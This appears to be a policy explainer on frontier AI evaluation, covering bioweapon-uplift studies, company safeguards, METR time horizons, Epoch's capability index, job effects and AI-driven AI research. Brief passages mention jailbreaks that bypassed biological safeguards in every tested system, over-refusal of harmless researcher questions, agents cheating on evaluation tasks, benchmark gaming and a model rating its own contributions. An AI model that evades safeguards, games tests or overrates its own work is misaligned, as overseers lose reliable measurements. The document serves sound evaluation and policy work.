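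The government did release 132 pages of documents that month. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had requested them under freedom of information law and then sued federal agencies, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who received the pages from the group, described the framework on 15 September as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The accord that six companies signed with Trump two weeks later concerns their own controls and auditors, not the NSA's threshold.

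On 9 October there was still no public definition of a covered model, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The Federation objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models before the agencies decide, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres could check a secret test without revealing it, and they don't depend on developers' money. They would be less independent of the government, because they depend on contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA.

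Jake Taylor, who helped to set up the body that became CAISI, wants it to publish a set of evaluations alongside the classified ones. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) responds to the objection that this would help adversaries by comparing evaluations to the algorithms that protect federal computers, which are public and which people trust because experts could examine them. The comparison supports publishing the method, the definition of the threshold and the error rates, but not the tasks. A good encryption algorithm stays secure when it is public because users keep their keys secret, whereas a test loses value once models have trained on its tasks. Taylor would begin with biodefence, child safety and tracing the origin of AI-generated material, so even if CAISI adopted the plan, outsiders would wait longer for a way to check the hacking threshold.

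## Can tests show whether AI helps people make biological weapons?

Researchers can't ethically or legally let a volunteer build a biological weapon to test whether AI helps, so they use safer substitutes, such as quizzes, written plans and ordinary laboratory work, and infer the danger from the results. Testers can measure hacking ability more directly, by letting a model attack a practice network.

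### From a quiz score to a real-world risk

The inference has four links, and each needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge: the model can answer difficult, relevant questions | A test that experts have also taken | Whether a novice can get the answers and use them |
| Planning: people write better plans with the model | A comparison with people who have only the internet, graded by experts who don't know who had AI | Whether the plans would work |
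| Laboratory skill: people can carry out the work | A trial in a real laboratory, with a comparison group | Whether they could get materials and equipment and avoid detection |
| Harm: more people cause an outbreak | Evidence about who would try and what stops them | Nearly everything, because no experiment can test it |

A large gain at one step of making a weapon may not increase the number of people who can complete every step. Suppose 1,000 people want to do harm, 100 of them can write a sound plan, and 50 have the laboratory skill to carry it out. AI then raises the number who can write a plan to 500. If planning ability and laboratory skill are unrelated, the number of people with both rises from 5 to 25. But if the 50 skilled people could all write a plan already, the number with both stays at 50. A test that measures only planning therefore can't show whether the danger has risen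 fivefold or not at all.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting results for each kind of user. Lone novices mainly gain information, while an organised group can combine that information with the skills and equipment it already has. State programmes may gain the least relative to what they can already do, but a small improvement to one could have greater consequences. The review also warns against comparing uplift figures from different kinds of study.

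### An early planning study

In 2024 RAND, a US research organisation, published a study in which 15 groups planned a biological attack on paper. Some groups had only the internet and others also had an AI model. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). If AI had made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one RAND found would still have arisen by chance about 64% of the time.

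RAND concluded that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. With 15 groups, the study could have detected only a very large change, so its result is weak evidence of no change. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that policymakers should not treat the finding as conclusive. The study also tested models from the summer of 2023, which are far weaker than those of late 2026.

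### What a virology quiz measures

In April 2025 two nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, published the Virology Capabilities Test. They developed its 322 multiple-choice questions with 57 virologists, who drew on practical problems from their own experiments. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored 53% of the experts and that OpenAI's later model, o3, scored at the 95th percentile. The experts answered questions in their own specialities.

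The AI Frontiers commentary argues that such models increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude", because hundreds of millions of people can now use skills that once belonged to a few hundred top virologists. This assumes that having access to good answers is the same as having the skill. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, makes the more cautious claim that the test measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". Its results cover only the 107 text questions in a 279-question version of the test, so readers can't compare them directly with scores that include the image questions.

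A low score on such a quiz is more informative than a high one. If a model knows much less than experts, it probably can't replace their advice, and companies used to rule out the risk on that basis. They can't do so when a model scores high, but a high score doesn't show that a novice could do the work.

### Novices at a computer

The next step is to test how well people do with help from the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Ten novices without a scientific background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each worked under one of these conditions. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outperformed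 experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities. The participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected their effort, and the researchers could not completely rule out cheating. The study shows that novices can get expert knowledge from a model, at least when the task is to answer questions on a computer. AI agents can also do longer computer-based biology tasks on their own. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), the leading agents match or exceed experts.

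Two studies asked novices for written instructions or plans instead of answers. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with a group using only the internet. This does not mean they were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, for example, 54% would succeed with it, which is 2.7 times as many.

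Before a model's release, Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, studied how people used it to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The participants had little or no relevant education. One group used the model from the start, a second used only internet search, and a third planned with internet search and then revised its plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. Some AI-assisted plans matched the quality of an experienced teacher's instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over internet search only for radiological weapons.

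### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory trials are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which volunteers with no laboratory experience attempted a common procedure, using either the internet alone or the internet and OpenAI's o1. The pilot had at most ten participants, so it was mainly useful for designing a larger trial.

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran that larger trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 77 novices to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. None had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models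 ran without their safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On growing cells, the easiest core task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a gap just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an analysis they chose after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included a small reduction in the chance of success.

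So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate seen in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Experts had also expected higher success rates. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records, to predict the results before they came out. The median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30% and 40%.

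### "Not shown" and "ruled out"

The Active Site trial did not show that AI helped novices complete the core tasks. Whether it ruled out a dangerous amount of help depends on how much help would be dangerous. A trial shows an increase of at least a given size if the whole confidence interval lies above that size, and rules out such an increase if the whole interval lies below it.

| Smallest increase in success that would matter | Did the trial show it? | Did the trial rule it out? |
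|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | No | No |
| 2 times | No | No |
| 3 times | No | Yes |

A company worried about a doubling would have to treat this result as inconclusive, while one worried only about a tripling could take some comfort from it. Each would need to choose its threshold before seeing the data. If AI made no difference and 6.6% of people succeeded, a trial would need roughly 460 people in each group, six times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling. Even then, the finding would apply only to the models, tasks and kinds of people tested.

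### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025, before the Active Site trial began, Anthropic had to decide how to release Claude Opus 4. Its framework at the time required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework also required them if Anthropic could not establish that a model was far enough below that level. Anthropic had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3. Opus 4 was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the substitute tasks. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Opus 4 while stating that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required it.

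Under ASL-3, automatic classifiers check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks and uses more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's parameters. One control limits how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which would slow the copying of a large model's files. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

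In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Safeguards of this kind can make misuse considerably harder. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for the first that worked across many biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours to find one for the second. They still found such a jailbreak in every system they tested.

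A danger that tests can't rule out is a good reason for measures that a company can reverse and that inconvenience users little. More drastic measures, such as withholding a model from the public, need stronger evidence or a much larger possible harm. One of the Active Site trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), adds that companies should build safeguards before a trial finds a danger, because developing them takes months. He accepts releasing a model first and tightening its safeguards if a trial finds a problem, but only where the company can still change the safeguards and the risk in the meantime is tolerable.

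The drawback of a rule-out standard is that the precaution can become permanent. Once models outscore experts on quizzes, only large trials can provide reassurance, and the question has to be answered again for each new model. Meanwhile, researchers' harmless questions are sometimes refused by mistake, though Anthropic made this less common when it loosened its filters in August 2026.

Companies also have to decide how much doubt counts as failing to rule something out. In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the level for new weapons. It was unsure of that verdict but released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as before. In 2025, when it had reached no verdict, it chose the stricter safeguards.

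### Do trials understate the risk, or do quizzes overstate it?

Some researchers think laboratory trials understate the risk because the trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help a model diagnose a problem. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

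Others think quizzes overstate the risk because the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work. The trial gives this view some support. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

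*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' notebooks and AI conversations, weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. It examined a task that began with a design step on a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got this step right. Only 12 of them finished the task, so nearly four-fifths seemed to have failed at the bench work. But only 29 had used a workable design in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) finished. Many of the others had followed bad advice from the models, which made mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

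This is good evidence that the trial understates what newer models could do at the design step, but weaker evidence about the whole process. Most of the 29 people who chose a workable design still failed. They may also have been more capable in general, so 41% could overstate how the others would have done at the bench.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Some practical skills are easier for novices to learn than experts expected, since more than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells. However, very few novices completed all the core tasks. Jia and colleagues, like Rodriguez and colleagues, write for SecureBio, which helped to create the virology quiz.

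The two sides are partly arguing about different models. Quiz scores overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory, and the trial may still understate how much late-2026 models would help them.

Neither kind of study measures how much greater skill raises the risk of harm, so estimates of this depend on judgement. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how likely people were to cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. It would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The forecasters thus expected a fivefold increase in laboratory success to raise the risk to a little over twice their initial estimate, presumably because an attacker needs more than skill.

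Novices may also be the wrong people to study. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Gounder (2026) counts five cases in *Anthropic report*. These cases don't establish that anyone was building a weapon or that Claude gave the scientists new abilities. But trained scientists already have the laboratory skill that most novices in the trial lacked, so a trial with novices can't show how much AI would help scientists.

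### What evidence would decide between them?

The most useful next study would repeat the Active Site trial with current models and the same tasks. If bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, many more people in the AI group should now finish the core tasks. If the main obstacle was hands-on skill, people in that group should make fewer design errors but still fail at the lab work. Parry's forecasters expect little change. Their median prediction is that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

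Researchers could also add a group that gets written advice from a human expert. If those people failed as often as everyone else, better advice from AI would be unlikely to help novices much. If they succeeded far more often, AI could become much more dangerous as its advice improved. Researchers could then add a group with some laboratory training to see whether AI helps most when the user already has practical skill.

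Finding people who can run such studies is harder than funding them, according to the co-author writing for METR. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology quiz and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Adding another AI model to a trial costs relatively little once the participants are in place. The co-author proposes a trial about every six months to check whether the quizzes, which companies can run on every new model, still predict what people can do in a laboratory.

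## What do trend measures tell policymakers about the pace of AI and about jobs?

Repeating a laboratory trial every six months would show how fast a danger is growing. Policymakers also want to know how fast AI in general is improving, so that they can judge how long they have to prepare and whether people will lose their jobs. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which an AI agent is expected to succeed half the time.

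### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

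Next, METR gives an AI model tools, adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. A program scores the results, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a logistic curve that slopes down from high success on short tasks to low success on long ones. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% success. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

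If h is the horizon and s is the slope, the chance of success on a task of length t is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s × log₂(t/h))). Suppose the horizon is 60 minutes and the slope is 0.6 for each doubling of length. A 4-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task has to be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes, and for a 99% chance, about 18 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

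Two agents with the same 50% point can have different success rates on shorter and longer tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. The table compares the two patterns for agents with a one-hour horizon.

| Task length | Success on the logistic curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
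|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 87% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The tasks that real models can complete half the time are also much longer than those they can complete most of the time. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, but its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). GPT-5's results also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

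### From minutes to a working week

In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. They found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They wrote that if the trend continued and also held for real work, AI systems would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

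METR enlarged its test from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new tasks lowered estimates for old models, raised them for some recent models, and shortened the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The doubling time also depends on where the trend starts. It is 196 days for models since 2019 and 89 days for models since 2024. Over one year, the horizon would grow by a factor of 3.6 at the first rate and 17 at the second.

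| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes | 2 to 8 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from the January update. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, so later estimates for those models may differ.

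The intervals widen because the test was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By early March, Cotra already considered that forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 very long software tasks at least some of the time. In May, METR warned that it could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

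METR replaced the test in November with one that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the work. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the horizon near the top of Cotra's January range, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

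*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adds the uncertainty in the human times, which METR's calculation treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could more than double or halve them. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had worked on the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also affect the doubling time. An official can therefore trust the claim that horizons double every few months more than any particular number of hours.

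A stable trend may still measure the wrong thing. *How to game the METR plot* objects that many tasks in the range that mattered in 2025 were hacking contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were deliberately training models to do. With only 14 tasks in that range, solving one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but the relationship is less smooth for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes.

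METR's tasks are also more clearly defined than most work, with full instructions and a score that a program can calculate. The people METR times have no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could. AI models did much worse on the tests of judgement in the November update. They designed evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

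Data from inside AI companies suggest an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calculated those estimates from a different index, not METR's direct measurements, so the conversion may account for part of the difference. Real work also includes badly specified or impossible requests, which METR tries to remove from its tests. Neither point seems likely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, so an official should not read a one-week horizon as a week of an employee's work.

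### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

METR had to build a new test when the old one became too easy for models. Epoch AI instead deals with saturation by combining scores from many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch compares the benchmarks using models that were tested on several of them.

The basic formula is another logistic curve. A model with ability C should score 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope a. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with ability. Epoch estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores it has.

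Suppose two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.1. One model scores 88% on the first, which puts it 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty, and 27% on the second, which puts it 10 points below. The second benchmark is therefore 30 points harder. Now suppose an old model scores 50% on the first benchmark only, and a new model scores 50% on the second only. The new model is 30 points more capable, although the two models have no benchmark in common. This comparison works only if the benchmarks stay the same and measure broadly the same ability, which is why a lasting scale needs anchor tasks.

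Epoch set the scale of its index arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models have meaning. Epoch scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Some results come from developers, who may publish only flattering ones, so Epoch also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards. Developers can still train models to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more, in which case the index would understate how far those models are behind.

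Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief*, and Epoch reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra, which was released two months before Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or between 2 and 3 points every two months. This time it rose by 5, but one jump is not enough to establish a faster trend. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still held, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to METR's own estimates.

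Small differences in score deserve little weight, partly because Epoch recalculates the whole scale when it adds data, so a model's score can change without a new test of that model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, whereas the later score is 169. Lee also reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167), a difference that the overall scores don't show.

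A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

### Can AI do work that people pay for?

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and product design. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as what a professional delivered. At launch, the best agent succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. With 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so chance can't explain either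 the rise or Fable's lead.

This is the strongest evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a program can score. But a client who gives every project to an AI agent still has to find out which results are good enough. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while running the AI and checking its work costs $80. Trying the AI first on 100 projects costs $8,000, plus $600 to hire a freelancer for each one it fails. The total is $66,500 at a 2.5% success rate and $43,400 at 41%, compared with $60,000 for using only freelancers. In this invented example, trying the AI first saves money once its success rate passes about 13%. Use can therefore stay low for a long time while ability grows, then rise quickly once the AI passes that threshold.

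METR measured the effect on people's work more directly in its 2025 study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It recruited 16 developers who knew their projects well and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. AI slowed the developers down by 19%, as mentioned earlier, but they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust surveys about productivity.

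METR updated that finding in February 2026, after a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, and some left out tasks they would have hated to do unaided, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR thought developers benefited more from AI than in early 2025 but called its data weak evidence about how much.

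METR's next design, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), doesn't require anyone to work without AI. In a pilot, participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and because it compared two AI models, it cannot show how much either helps compared with no AI. But if METR kept the same task and access to an old model, it could measure each new model against the same baseline.

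### Ability, use and job loss

Tests of AI ability measure whether a model can do a task, but not how much people use it for that task or how that use affects employment. Suppose AI can do 40% of the tasks in an occupation, firms use it for half of those, and it halves the time they take. AI then speeds up 20% of all tasks, so the same output needs 10% less labour. Employment falls by 10% if customers buy the same amount, but if lower prices lead them to buy 15% more, it rises by 3.5%, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035.

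Usage data supply some of what trend measures leave out. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 47% of developers said they used AI tools every day. Anthropic's Economic Index, which studies how people use Claude, finds that the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, much as it does in METR's tests. The company estimates each occupation's exposure by weighting tasks by Claude's success rate and by their importance to the job. Including success rates changes how some occupations rank, such as data entry keyers and database architects, because Claude does large parts of their work well. These estimates don't forecast job losses, and Claude's users aren't a random sample of workers.

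Employment data show little sign of mass job loss so far. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss more than a million people a month.

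The count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count misses companies that stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off. National totals can also hide losses in one group behind gains in another. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design and customer service, but estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the earlier trend.

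Comparing similar workers is more informative. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses US payroll records to compare occupations with different exposure to AI. After adjusting for changes affecting whole firms, it reports that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly. This fits the idea that AI replaces entry-level work first, but exposure to AI was not randomly assigned, and technology companies were cutting back for other reasons in those years.

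### How much AI research does AI do?

AI companies face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than most employers because the people who build the models can use them immediately. The models' abilities might therefore affect the pace of the companies' own research before they affect other work. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

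Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. A model may overrate work that resembles its own or lack information about who had an idea first, though Anthropic's staff could make similar mistakes in a survey. The February share was below 1%, so the rater could not have wrongly credited Claude with as much as 5% of the work that people led that month. This limits that kind of error in the estimate only if Anthropic used the same rater and instructions in both months. Outsiders could check the estimate by having people rate a random sample of the same projects without seeing the model's ratings.

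The share also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and nothing else changed, the company would finish its work at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if a shortage of computing power delays experiments.

Two other partial measures of AI progress are the share of code that AI writes and how often its judgement matches researchers'. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, the company said, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and by September the figure was over 90%. The share of code Claude writes is weak evidence about who decided what to build. In a separate experiment, Claude matched researchers' judgement about the next step in difficult research sessions 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

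METR has examined Anthropic's claims more closely than any other outsider. In May, it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR (2026) also cited its own research on how badly people answer such surveys. In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

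In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors).

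Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on a doubling of progress, and the range includes values on both sides of that threshold. Readers can't narrow the range themselves. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz concludes from a simple extrapolation that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. An estimate that could be as low as 1.3 is too uncertain to support a date, but it is a strong reason to measure again soon.

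### Where the figures reach policy

The main official reports on AI cite time horizons. The UN panel reports that they double every four to seven months. The International AI Safety Report states that agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, which is close to the late-2025 horizons at an 80% success rate. At the 50% success rate METR usually uses, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of nearly three hours at the time. Both figures describe the same generation of models, so an official who quotes either one needs to include the success rate.

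None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU uses a time horizon or an ECI score as an automatic trigger. Trend measures mostly influence how urgent officials think a problem is. This matters because a one-month difference in the doubling time could make a rule late in the earlier lead-time example. A time horizon would be a weak basis for an automatic trigger, since METR's January change of tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time by a fifth.

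In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan object to predicting AI's effects on society from its abilities. They expect abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of the effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Even if AI finds new drugs much faster, for example, clinical trials still take years. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that even a transformative technology such as electricity can be "normal" in this sense. They want institutions to reform, including by finding out whether drug testing can safely become faster, and don't conclude that governments can wait.

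They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. METR's tests of judgement also suggest such a gap, but the jump in the Remote Labor Index suggests that models are improving quickly at some work that only people can assess, too.

Kapoor and colleagues' argument is convincing about most jobs. Firms have to buy the tools, reorganise work and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If that takes years, one would expect a gap like the one between a one-week time horizon and 4.0% unemployment. The argument applies less to dangers that don't require wide adoption. A single group of attackers can use a new model the day it is released, and an AI company can use one for research even earlier. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of such research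 use seriously, and plan to keep testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research.

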